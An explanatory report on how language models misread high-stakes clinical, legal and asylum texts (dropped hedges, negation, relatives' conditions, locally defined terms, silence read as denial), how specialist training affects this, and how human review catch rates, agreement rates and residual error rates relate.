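# Human review of language models in high-stakes text: how to structure it and when to reduce it

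## The texts, the models and the people who check them

Large language models produce text by predicting it a fragment at a time, using patterns learned from large collections of writing. Hospitals, law firms and government departments use them to summarise records, pull facts from files and prepare documents for signature. In human review, a person checks the model's output before or after anyone relies on it. Review takes time, so organisations want to know how much each use needs and when they can safely do less.

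The reviewer is there to catch errors as small as one lost word, as when a hospital doctor writes "possible pneumonia" in a patient's notes and the model summarizes it as "pneumonia". Du, Lu and Qu (2026) use this example in *Possible or Definite?* to introduce a test of whether models keep the doubt in clinicians' notes. The three models they tested often lost it. Du, Lu and Qu point out that a possible diagnosis may call for another scan, while a definite one may lead straight to treatment.

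Several people may act on that summary. The patient's family doctor reads it and has no reason to order the scan that the hospital doctor had in mind. A clerk turns the diagnosis into a billing code, and in the United States the effect of the lost word depends on whether the patient was an outpatient or an inpatient. FPM's *Three things to remember when choosing a code without a diagnosis* (2019) explains that outpatient coders may not report a condition the doctor has marked as "probable", only the symptoms, signs or test results. If the summary omits that word, a disease enters the record that the rules would have kept out. For inpatients, the official guidelines that appear in RACmonitor's *Don't be Uncertain about Uncertain Diagnoses* tell coders to treat a diagnosis that is still "possible" at discharge as if it were established, so the code is the same with or without the word.

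Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported a much cruder error in the medical record of a healthy man in his twenties in London. He had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. His general practice used Annie, an Anima Health tool that suggests codes and a summary for incoming documents, and the resulting entry in his record listed chest pain, "likely angina" and type 2 diabetes, with medicines and doses. He then received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, presumably because of that entry. A nurse taking his blood the next day questioned the diagnosis, and together they found the summary in his notes. According to a National Health Service (NHS) representative, the practice's human checker had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, then lost track and saved the original version.

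### What makes a text high-stakes

A field of text is high-stakes when an error can injure someone or deprive them of a right, the error is not apparent from the text itself, and the people who act on the text have not seen its source. Most bad summaries do little harm. If a model garbles the minutes of a meeting, for example, the people who attended can notice and correct the mistakes.

An AI scribe, a tool that records a consultation and writes the note, dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination" for a patient in England. The patient then wrongly believed they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports the case, citing a warning from Healthwatch England, the patients' watchdog. The sentence reads naturally without "null", so nothing in its wording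 would alert a doctor skimming the note before signing it. In *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) say invented content is also hard to spot because it has the same confident tone as the rest. They add that clinical shorthand is easy to misread. "AF", for example, can mean atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, or "afebrile", meaning without fever.

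Patients sometimes notice errors that professionals missed. One person who wrote in for Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary, but that person was a healthcare professional. Healthwatch collected only 44 such stories, from people who chose to send them, and it says nobody yet knows whether AI scribes make more errors than clinicians writing their own notes.

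Much of the meaning of a legal text is in its exceptions. For example, a lease might let a tenant leave after twelve months "provided that no rent is outstanding". A summary that leaves out this condition still reads well, but a tenant who relies on it may serve a notice that has no effect.

In public administration, officials may use a model's text to make decisions about the person it describes. The British Home Office uses a language model to summarise the interviews in which asylum seekers explain why they need protection. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots in which specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The tool went into regular operation on 27 April 2026. In *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to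 Parliament, a minister gave the assurance that decision-makers must still read all the evidence in a claim. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* objects that caseworkers have no duty to verify the summary against the transcript. Both statements can be true, since a caseworker may read the whole transcript without comparing the summary with it. *AI in Asylum Decisions* also reports that applicants, who know best what they meant to say, cannot see or correct the summaries.

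Social work has the same problem on a smaller scale. Social Work Today reports a social worker's account of a transcription tool whose summary indicated suicidal thoughts, although the client had voiced none. The next person to read that file may well plan around the fabricated risk.

### What the reviewer has to compare

A *draft* is any text or decision that a model produces and a person has not yet accepted. A *misreading* is an output that changes the meaning of the source, including how certain something is, whom it concerns or what it excludes. One example is an output that drops the "null" from "null demyelination". *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes another, in which a chart summary changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe".

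An *omission* is a misreading in which something that matters in the source is missing from the draft. The ten physicians in that chart study reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 model drafts that found six omissions. In 21 of the 36 notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same cases, the physician had left out the same item. Most of these gaps probably endangered nobody, which is why the definition counts only missing items that matter.

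In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams and colleagues examined summaries of 100 emergency visits and concluded that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. Such an average can still include a few errors that would hurt someone badly, so this report uses a separate term, *serious error*, for a misreading that could cause injury or the loss of a right if nobody corrects it.

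How hard it is to find a misreading depends on the task the model was doing. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) rank medical uses by how much the system is allowed to do, from explaining what a scan is to preparing an order for a doctor to sign. They argue that each level also has the unsolved problems of the levels below it. For a reviewer, the work divides slightly differently, into extracting, summarising, drafting and deciding.

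**Extracting** means pulling named facts out of a text, such as the list of medicines in a discharge note. The reviewer compares each item with the passage it came from, checking that the drug and dose are correct, that the passage is about the patient rather than a relative, and that the patient is taking the drug rather than allergic to it. The reviewer then has to search the source for items missing from the list. Ye and colleagues cite comparisons in which extraction tools often missed negations and misread abbreviations.

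**Summarising** requires the reviewer to check both that the source supports each statement with the same degree of certainty and that the summary omits nothing a reader would need. The second check takes longer because the reviewer has to read all the material that the summary was supposed to save them from reading. The first can also be slow if the summary doesn't show where in the source each statement comes from. The asylum summaries in the pilot had no references to the transcript, and some caseworkers told the Home Office that this was why the tool saved them little time.

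**Drafting** produces a new document, such as a letter or a set of instructions for the patient, which may contain things that are not in the file. The reviewer therefore has to check the draft against what happened as well as against the notes. Artsi and colleagues list details invented in the emergency summaries that Williams's team studied, including specialist follow-ups that nobody had arranged. One draft in the 50-draft audit recorded a splint that nobody had applied. A reviewer with only the paperwork can see that the notes do not mention a splint, but someone who was in the room knows whether one was applied.

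**Deciding** means that the model's output is the outcome, for example that a claim fails or a prescription continues. The reviewer has to weigh the decision against the evidence and the relevant rule, which is close to making the decision again. The Home Office says its tool does not decide claims, because a caseworker cannot use it alone to decide one. Open Rights Group responds that whoever supplies the text a caseworker reads first also shapes what the caseworker sees. This objection is fair, and it applies to any summary that a busy person reads before the source.

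### How a model is fitted to a field

General models learn from text of every kind, and an organisation has several ways to fit one to its own documents.

A hospital can train the model further on text from one field, which engineers call fine-tuning. This adjusts the model's numerical weights until the field's usage becomes the more likely prediction, and the result is a *specialist model*. On a prescription, "OD" means "once daily" in Britain but "right eye" in North America. A model trained further on British notes should favour the British meaning. However, the knowledge is spread through the weights, so a reviewer who doubts an output has no passage to look up. The hospital can do this training itself on an openly available model or, as Artsi and colleagues note, buy a finished product and leave such choices to the vendor.

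Retrieval gives a model information without changing its weights. A search program looks through a chosen collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. A second Home Office asylum tool works this way, finding and summarising official notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. Staff can update the collection without retraining the model, and reviewers can check the output against the source documents. They still need to do so, because the search may return outdated or conflicting sources, and Ye and colleagues report that models often cite papers that do not fully support the statement.

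The easiest method is to write instructions into the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. Du and colleagues tested two prompts on the same two tasks, a handover summary for clinicians and a plain-language version for patients. One prompt contained only the task and the source text. The other added instructions to rely only on the source, introduce no new diagnoses and keep uncertain statements uncertain. The longer prompt did not fully prevent the distortion. Anyone with access can improve a prompt in a minute, but they can also change it without the reviewers noticing. Outsiders may never see the prompt. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office has refused to disclose the one behind its interview summaries.

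Products often combine these methods. The models in *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* had both further training and instructions, but the detailed and generic versions still produced discharge instructions with omissions and invented content.

### The vocabulary of review

In *pre-release review*, a person checks the draft before it takes effect. The specialists who vetted the asylum summaries and the checker in the London practice both did this. *Retrospective review* happens afterwards, once the letter has gone out or the entry is in the record. Patients do this without pay when they find mistakes in their own notes.

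In *sampled review*, a person checks a random share of the drafts, before or after release. The Home Office did something similar in its pilot. It reviewed a selection of finished asylum decisions from caseworkers with and without the tool and found about the same quality in both groups. In *escalation*, a case goes to a person because a rule requires it, the model flags it or the person affected asks for it. For example, a hospital might require a pharmacist to read every summary that mentions a blood thinner, regardless of which other summaries it samples.

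Three rates describe how well review works, and people often confuse them. The *catch rate* is the share of errors in drafts that a reviewer finds. Measuring it requires someone who already knows where the errors are. In the 50-draft audit, five of six physicians deleted the mention of a splint that nobody had applied, which is a catch rate of 83%, but for only one error. The physician who left it in was the least experienced of the six.

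The *agreement rate* is the share of a model's decisions that a reviewer accepts. Organisations can calculate it easily from their logs, but a reviewer who accepts everything without looking scores 100%. The *residual error rate* is the share of documents still wrong after review, which is what matters to the patient. The London checker caught the error but the record stayed wrong, so the case would count towards both the catch rate and the residual error rate.

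### A running example

AI tools already draft discharge summaries, the letters that go with patients when they leave hospital. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study in which a model wrote first drafts for clinicians to correct. The drafts sometimes contained incorrect information. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* quotes a warning that mistakes could be missed if clinicians rely too much on AI and stop checking carefully. Researchers call this over-reliance *automation bias*.

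The hospital and figures in this example are invented. The hospital's tool drafts 1,000 discharge summaries a month. Of these, 5% contain a misreading, including the 0.5% of all drafts in which the misreading is serious. A clinician reads every draft before release and catches one misreading in three, a rate that experiments on reviewers make plausible. For simplicity, each draft has at most one misreading, and reviewers are as likely to catch a serious one as a trivial one, fix every one they catch, and leave correct drafts unchanged.

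| Per month | In the drafts | Caught | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with any misreading | 50 | about 17 | about 33 |
| Summaries with a serious error | 5 | about 1.7 | about 3.3 |

The 5% is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. Published error counts vary widely with the model and the definition of an error. The 50-draft audit found seven errors, while Artsi and colleagues report that only a third of the summaries Williams's team obtained from GPT-4, now an old model, had no errors.

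Over a year, the tool produces 60 drafts with a serious error. Clinicians catch 20 of these in review, and the other 40 reach a patient or a family doctor. The log still looks good, because clinicians change only about 17 drafts in 1,000, an agreement rate of 98.3%. If they caught every error, they would change 50 in 1,000 and the agreement rate would fall to 95%.

The same arithmetic covers partial review. If *e* is the share of drafts with an error, *c* the catch rate and *s* the share of drafts that a person reads, picked at random before release, then the residual error rate is *e* × (1 − *c* × *s*). At a catch rate of one in three, reading every draft lowers the error rate from 5% to 3.3%, while reading a tenth lowers it only to 4.8%. A sample of that size removes hardly any errors, but the hospital can use it to learn about the drafts nobody read. Learning about serious errors this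 way is slow. A monthly sample of 100 summaries contains one serious error every two months on average, so a reviewer who catches one in three will find about one every six months.

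## How language models misread specialist text

Language models can misread a source in ways other than dropping a word like "possible" or "null". The table gives a short example of each common error.

| What goes wrong | Source text | Wrong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Negation and its scope | "No fever or cough since Monday, some chest pain" | The patient has no chest pain |
| Degree of certainty | "Shadow on left lung, cannot exclude tumour" | The patient has a lung tumour |
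| Something to check | "CT scan to rule out a clot in the lung" | The patient has a clot in the lung |
| Time | "History of heart failure" | The heart failure has resolved |
| Person | "Sister had a heart attack at 45" | The patient had a heart attack at 45 |
| Locally defined term | "Report any misuse of the Trademarks", in a contract that defines "Trademarks" as the names in Exhibit A | The distributor must report misuse of any similar name |
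| Exception | "The tenant may sublet, except to a company" | The tenant may sublet to anyone |
| Silence | Notes that never mention smoking | The patient does not smoke |

### Negation

A model has to notice a negating word and also work out which words it applies to. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) treats these as separate abilities and tests the second by having models mark those words. In the table's first example, "no" applies to the fever and the cough but not to the chest pain.

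*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Truong and colleagues that GPT-3 and similar early language models often failed to account for negation. Larger models did no better, and sometimes did worse, unless their makers had also trained them to follow instructions.

Plain negations now cause much less trouble. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify phrases such as "negative for", it scored 95 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that accuracy on sentences with the same meaning differed greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix or the word "not". Clinicians negate with both prefixes and separate words, as in "afebrile" and "no fever".

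A model can read a negation correctly and still be wrong about the patient. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* (de Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) describes a note from a Brazilian hospital that contains the local shorthand for "denies diabetes" but also records long-term use of metformin, a diabetes drug, and a blood test result consistent with diabetes. Two of the five models in the study reported no diabetes. The other three inferred that the patient had it, which the researchers counted as correct.

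*CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a prostate cancer study, is stricter and instructs the model not to infer a diagnosis from medication alone. Either approach can be sensible, but a hospital has to choose one, or two reviewers may mark the same draft differently.

### Doubt that disappears

*Possible or Definite?*, a test on hospital documents by Du and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on how language models lose the doubt expressed in a text. Du and colleagues collected 1,200 documents, 200 of each of six types, including sections of discharge summaries and radiology reports, and whole pathology reports. A rule-based program searched these for phrases that express a degree of certainty and linked each phrase to the medical term it qualifies. They avoided using a language model for this step because the same kind of system would then have produced both the labels and the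 answers.

The program found 9,184 pairs of phrase and term, at five levels of certainty. A condition could be certainly absent ("no evidence of"), probable ("likely"), possible ("cannot exclude") or indeterminate ("unclear"). The fifth level covers conditions the writer mentions only as something to check, with a phrase such as "rule out" or just a question mark.

Three models, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the clinician summary and the patient version of each document, once with the plain prompt and once with the added instructions. The table shows the range across the models. Its last two columns count only items that a model kept.

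| Task and prompt | Items kept | Certainty preserved | Turned into a definite claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient version, plain prompt | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, with instructions | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |
| Clinician summary, plain prompt | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Clinician summary, with instructions | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |

With the plain prompt, the models preserved the original level of certainty in only 34% to 46% of the items they kept, and they turned about two in five into definite claims. Only about 2% of kept items became less certain than in the source. Instructions to preserve hedges helped, but at best the models preserved the original certainty only about 63% of the time.

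The instructions also led the models to keep more items, which offset part of the benefit. With the plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's clinician summaries kept 50 of every 100 source items, of which 23 had the right level of certainty and 19 had become definite. With the instructions, they kept 62, of which 39 had the right level of certainty and 15 had become definite. The number of items that had become definite therefore fell by only about a fifth.

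The documents contain nearly eight such items each, so even with the instructions, each summary had about one unjustified definite claim. That is far more than in the invented hospital, where only 5% of drafts contain any misreading. Du and colleagues favoured documents with many kinds of hedge, and some of the changes may not have affected anyone's care. Still, drafts at a hospital whose notes are full of "possible" and "rule out" could easily contain more errors than the example assumes.

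These were smaller models from 2025, used without extra training on clinical text, and stronger models may do better. Two of the researchers checked the labels on 891 pairs and judged 82% correct, so the scoring will sometimes have penalised a faithful summary. More than a third of the pairs are plain negations, and the published rates do not separate these from real hedges. But faulty labels cannot explain why the same models did 7 to 19 percentage points better on the same documents when the prompt changed.

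#### Recognising a hedge and keeping it

Gemini 2.5 Flash often recognised hedges that it failed to keep. Du and colleagues gave it definitions of five levels of certainty and asked it to classify the phrase in each of 500 short passages, 100 per level, and it got 78% right. In its clinician summaries with the plain prompt, only 46% of the items it kept had the right level.

The classification prompt required the model to judge only how certain the writer was about a named medical term, whereas the summary prompt required a concise, accurate account of the most important information and did not mention hedges. Du and colleagues suggest that the model can recognise uncertainty but gives it too little priority when the summary must also be brief and fluent. The gain from the longer prompt supports this, since the added instructions contained no medical knowledge.

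However, the model often confused neighbouring levels of certainty, and it was weakest on "possible" conditions, with an F1 score of 67. When ranking five passages from most to least certain, it got the whole order right 48% of the time. Even a model meant to keep every hedge would therefore turn some "possible" findings into "probable" ones.

A separate check that compares each hedge in the draft with the source, also done by a model, might catch some of these errors. Du and colleagues propose this kind of check but did not test it. A standard automatic score of similarity between source and output would not have exposed the problem, because it stayed between 82% and 86% under every prompt.

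Phrases such as "rule out" need particular care because they give the reason for a test, not its result. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76 on these phrases and 95 on plain negations. The distinction can also be lost before a model writes anything. Stinard (2026) points out in *ClinicalBench* that several systems discard the label that separates "patient has diabetes" from "rule out diabetes" when they turn medical notes into a searchable network of facts.

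### Whose illness, and when

A patient's file covers many years and often several family members. Stinard, an emergency physician, wrote 400 questions about 43 hospital patients to test whether a model can read such a file correctly. The questions ask about negated or uncertain facts, relatives' illnesses, the order of events, and what is currently true of the patient.

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 59% of the questions correctly when given all of a patient's notes in the prompt, but only 18% of those about the patient's current state. Stinard compared this with a system that labels each fact as present, absent, possible, past or belonging to a relative, and then selects facts to suit the type of question. That system scored 70% on current state, 82% on negation, 50% on uncertainty and 57% on family history. Claude did about as well as the system on the last three.

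The labelled system's overall advantage depended on telling it the question type. It scored 68.5% when given the type. When it had to infer the type from keywords, it scored 60.2%, almost the same as the model with all the notes.

Labels alone had mixed effects. Compared with an unlabelled version of the same system, they raised accuracy by 23 points on negated facts and 15 points on uncertain ones, but lowered it by 30 points on past illness. For one question about past conditions, the system retrieved a "present" label for gallstones from an old note. The label was correct when the note was written, but the gallstones had since resolved.

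All these scores are rough, because a program marked the answers by looking for keywords and 56% of the reference answers in a sample Stinard checked were defective. The main cause was itself a misreading of time. The program that generated the reference answers took "history of heart failure" to mean that the condition had resolved, but clinicians usually use the phrase for a chronic condition. In eight other questions, the reference answer wrongly attributed a disease from the family history section to the patient. Stinard also built the labelled system and founded a company that is exploring its use. The benchmark is better evidence that these errors are easy to make than of how often current models make them.

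Older and smaller models struggled to distinguish patients' conditions from their relatives'. De Jesus and colleagues tested whether models could extract a family history of conditions such as diabetes and stroke from the Brazilian notes. GPT-4o mini reached a balanced accuracy of 0.96, but the much smaller LLaMA 8B reached 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Words with a local meaning

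A contract can give an ordinary word a special meaning on page 2 and then use it without explanation on page 40. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested what models do when they see the later passage without the definition.

Wu and Xiao first tested whether models can follow a definition at all, using 1,244 questions whose prompts give a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0%. When the researchers removed the definition, both GPT models answered according to the word's ordinary meaning about 98% of the time.

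The main test used invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were common words with a new meaning, others were made-up words, and the rest kept their usual meaning. Each multiple-choice question had four options. Without definitions, GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7% for made-up words and 4.2% for words with their usual meaning.

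A short definition cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's overall error rate from 18.2% to 1.8%. Part of that improvement may come from matching words, since the right option often shared wording with the definition. On questions without that clue, the model's error rate still fell from 31% to 9%.

#### Why repeated answers give little warning

Asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers vary can miss many errors. Wu and Xiao tested this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had answered 229 of 761 questions wrongly, by drawing ten more answers to each question. For 93 of the 229, all ten were the same wrong answer, and a majority vote corrected only 38% of the errors. The model's stated confidence did not help either, since on redefined common words it separated wrong answers from right ones no better than chance.

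A second model may not help much more. DeepSeek V4 Flash also got wrong 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with about 29% expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. This overlap could partly reflect questions that are hard for other reasons. Even so, a hospital or law firm should not treat agreement between two models as independent confirmation.

Asking DeepSeek V4 Flash to define the term first raised its accuracy only from 70% to 71%, while giving it the source's definition raised accuracy to 97%. The model's own definitions corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 right ones wrong.

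#### Real contracts

The "Trademarks" example comes from a real distribution agreement in which the word covers only the names listed in an exhibit. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly answered a question about whether the distributor had to report misuse of a similar name outside that list. It answered correctly when given the definition.

Wu and Xiao put 1,500 questions about commercial contracts to GPT-5.6 Terra. They did not test GPT-6 Astra on contracts. The set contained more difficult questions than a random sample would. Adding definitions raised accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%, a much smaller gain than with the invented vocabularies. With definitions, GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 163 of its 320 errors but got 83 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

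Some of those errors probably remained because the definition refers to another part of the contract. Others may come from faulty questions, since models drafted both the questions and the answers. One of the researchers checked 27 questions from across the study, most of which two other models had disagreed about, and found that 14 were invalid or lacked support in the source. On a separate set of 671 contract questions written around the definitions, supplying the exact contract wording raised accuracy from 77% to 98%.

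Tools that rely on retrieval can easily miss a definition. In Wu and Xiao's search experiments on contracts, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. But not every task depends on definitions. Adding them to two existing tests of contract reading changed the scores by little more than one percentage point.

### Exceptions and silence

A draft may omit an exception, or the exception's scope may be unclear in the source. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compares the formal rules that eight models produced from the same legal provisions. The models split evenly on an exception in the European Union's AI Act that mentions biometric data and law enforcement. Four treated it as exempting any use by law enforcement, while the other four also required that the data had been lawfully acquired. The European Commission's guidelines and analyses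 by civil-society groups differ on the same wording, so neither reading is clearly wrong, but a draft that presented either as settled would mislead its reader.

Older models were poor at noticing omissions. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in thousands of contracts, including deleted terms and misused definitions, and asked four older models whether each contract contained a discrepancy. In one set, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 96% of the contracts with certain planted omissions, but it also flagged nearly all the sound ones, so a reviewer would have learned almost nothing from its warnings.

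#### Reading silence as denial

When a document does not mention something, a model may treat it as ruled out. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (Mridul, Kapa and Seneviratne, 2026) tested three models on ten simplified life insurance contracts and 58 scenarios, such as a suicide 13 months after the policy began. For each contract, the models had to decide whether the scenario was covered, denied, or "not applicable" because no clause governed it.

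Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 88% of cases, ChatGPT-5.3 in 73% and Gemini 3 in 65%. Claude may have had an advantage because the researchers had used the same model to write the contracts, which an expert then reviewed. The three models made 430 errors in total, and in 207 of these they answered "denied" when the right answer was "not applicable".

One contract, for example, had no clause about borrowing against the policy, and all three models classified a loan request as denied. Mridul and colleagues suggest that the models were probably applying a different rule, under which anything not granted in the policy is denied, rather than missing any text. The difference may not matter much to a customer who wants a loan.

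This error matters more when the missing clause is an exclusion. In another scenario, the insured person dies in a car accident with a blood alcohol level above the legal limit. Most of the contracts had no exclusion for alcohol, so the ordinary death benefit was still payable, but many of the models' answers were "denied" or "not applicable". A family that relied on such an answer might never make a claim.

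Voting would not have solved the problem here either. The majority answer from the three models was right in 84% of cases, which is worse than Claude alone.

Medical notes raise the same difficulty. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) used three wordings of a request to have GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it fill in 17 fields from discharge summaries with "yes", "no" or "not documented". Most of the disagreement between the three wordings disappeared when Murin merged "no" with "not documented", so the models disagreed mainly on whether a doctor had ruled a finding out, not on whether the notes recorded it as present. The larger model was no more consistent overall than the smaller one. Murin measured only consistency, so the study does not establish which answers were right.

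People do not always draw this distinction consistently either. The reviewers who labelled the Brazilian notes for de Jesus and colleagues marked a condition as absent whenever the notes did not mention it. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (Wang and Chen, 2026) had people check questions and answers that a model had written from research abstracts. Their ratings differed largely because one checker used "no" and "no evidence" differently from the rest. *CONTEXT-PCa* avoids the problem by requiring the model to return an explicit blank for anything the notes do not mention, so that the next person knows to ask.

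### Why models make these errors

Language models learn from what people usually write, so they tend to favour a word's usual meaning. In Wu and Xiao's experiment, familiar words with a new meaning caused far more errors than made-up words. This is good evidence for that tendency, because if the models had only lacked information, the words they had never seen should have caused the most errors.

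In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) measured the same expectation by hiding a negotiated term in real contracts and asking people and models to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time and the models 88% of the time. The models were almost perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual.

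The models were guessing hidden text in this test, so the results do not show that models misread unusual terms they can see. Their guesses also depended on more than what contracts usually say, since they changed when Arbel and Hoffman changed other terms in the contract. Even on the unusual terms, the models did better than any group of people tested.

Models may lose some hedges because they tend to produce confident statements. Du and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models learned this tendency from texts whose writers had removed hedges for simplicity. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models prioritize helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing doubt. That finding concerns a model's doubts about its own answers rather than a doctor's doubts about a patient. However, the people who checked the model-written questions for Wang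 and Chen saw a similar problem in text based on a source, where the questions sometimes understated the uncertainty in the abstracts or did not reflect an explicit statement that the evidence was weak.

Shortening a text probably adds to the problem. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examines summaries of Japanese YouTube videos and finds that summarising mainly removed conversational hedges and kept more of the formal ones. If the same happens with recorded consultations, a summary would be more likely to drop a doctor's spoken "I'm not really sure" than a written "cannot exclude".

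Shortening cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Possible or Definite?*, the patient versions lost more information about certainty than the clinician summaries did, although only the summary prompt asked for a concise text. Those versions dropped more items, so they may have been shorter anyway. But a model also has many chances to turn "cannot exclude" into "has" when it replaces technical language with plain words.

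The evidence that missing context causes misreadings is strongest for terms with a local definition, because most of the errors on Wu and Xiao's invented vocabularies disappeared when they added the definitions. Other errors occur even when the context is present. Models mishandled hedges that were in the source text, and Claude Opus 4.6 did badly on a patient's current state with all of the patient's notes in the prompt. The remedy therefore depends on the error. A contract tool needs the definitions, a summariser needs instructions about hedges, and an extraction tool needs a way to record that the source doesn't contain the information.

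### What newer models have overcome

The strongest models now follow a definition in the prompt almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra made almost no errors on Wu and Xiao's redefinition questions, which came from a 2023 collection of tasks on which larger models had tended to do worse than smaller ones. Models have also become much better at recognising plain negations. That progress may not extend to every model or every kind of sentence. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the wording contained a simple negation, and every time when it contained a compound one.

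Better models still make mistakes when definitions are missing. GPT-6 Astra got more than a third of the questions about redefined common words wrong. In the insurance test, which used models from early 2026, the most common error was treating a text's silence on a point as a denial. It is still unclear whether better models misread hedges, because *Possible or Definite?* covers only the three smaller models. Du and colleagues suggest that further training on their labelled documents might help models preserve the doubts a doctor expresses, but they have not tried it.

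## What training on specialist text changes

If a hospital's tool drops hedges or misreads abbreviations, a specialist model trained on far more clinical text may do better, depending on the task. Specialist training has helped most with narrow tasks that have labelled examples of the right answer. It has helped much less when the model is given the source document, as it is when drafting a discharge summary.

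### A medical model that did worse on medical words

In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared the general version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, with UltraMedical, a version trained further on medical text. Both were the small size, with 8 billion weights.

In the first test, the models saw a term from a hospital note and had to choose its definition from five similar ones. The result was close to a tie. The general model got 76.1% right and the specialist 74.1%, with overlapping margins of error, and the gap shrank to 0.3 points when Keng and Sun removed the instruction to act as a clinical assistant.

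In the second test, the models had to decide whether a term was medical jargon in its context, a word that a layperson would probably not understand. The general model got 58.8% right and the specialist 53.1%, where guessing would score 50%. The general model scored higher with every prompt wording Keng and Sun tried.

The two models made opposite mistakes. The specialist alone was wrong on 368 of the 2,990 items, and in 367 of these it mistook an ordinary word, such as "elevated" or "vaccination", for jargon. The general model alone was wrong on 197, and in 196 of these it mistook jargon for ordinary language, such as "dressings" in the sense of wound coverings and "compression" as a treatment for vein disease. Keng and Sun suggest that medical training led the specialist to rely too much on the clinical setting and too little on the word itself.

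Some of the 367 mistakes are debatable. All the terms came from a collection in which experts had marked words that would be hard for someone with a seventh-grade education. A program then reclassified a term as ordinary if its medical definition was close enough to an everyday one. So some patients may not know the "ordinary" words. In a tool that explains hard words to patients, an unnecessary explanation of "vaccination" would also do less harm than a missing explanation of "compression".

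#### Overconfidence and its source

The specialist model was more confident in its mistakes than the general model. A model gives each possible answer a score, and the gap between the scores shows how strongly it favours one. On items that only one of the two models got wrong, the average gap was 3.04 when the specialist was wrong and 1.64 when the general model was wrong. With two possible answers, gaps of that size correspond to about 95% and 84% confidence in the wrong answer. In both tests, the specialist's high-confidence answers were right less often than its confidence implied.

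To find out what the training had changed, Keng and Sun split each model's output into the contributions of its 1,056 components. These are the attention heads, which carry information between words, and the blocks that process the result. The two models relied on mostly the same components, and the same four were the most useful for choosing definitions in both. But the specialist model gave more weight to a few components that favoured the answer "jargon".

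A program then adjusted how much each component counted, without changing the rest of the model. It turned two components down almost to zero, and the specialist's score on spotting jargon rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, recovering about half the gap. The same procedure lowered the general model's score by one point. Medical training therefore seems to have amplified what the model had already learned about jargon rather than reorganised it, although the method tracks only direct contributions to the answer and could miss deeper changes. The two components were also among the most useful for choosing definitions, so a correction for one task could harm another.

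This result comes from one pair of small models and may be due to UltraMedical's particular training data and method. Keng and Sun could not train a reliable version of their own to check. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) found that medical training often made models worse at handling numbers in clinical text, but that UltraMedical beat its base model at comparing and combining values. This may be because its training included worked reasoning.

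### Where specialist training helps

A small model trained on specialist text can find negations much better than general models without that training. In *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, Diaz Ochoa, Layer and colleagues (2025) used emergency notes from a hospital in Stuttgart. Two people marked the symptoms, body parts and negations in 150 notes, and the researchers used most of these notes to train a model that labels words instead of writing text. It scored 84 out of 100 on F1 for negation, compared with 35 for GLiNER, a general labelling tool, and 25 for Mistral-Nemo, a general language model with 12 billion weights.

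The test covered only about 22 notes, and neither of the other models was trained on the task. The result shows the value of labelled examples, but we can't separate their effect from that of pretraining on medical text.

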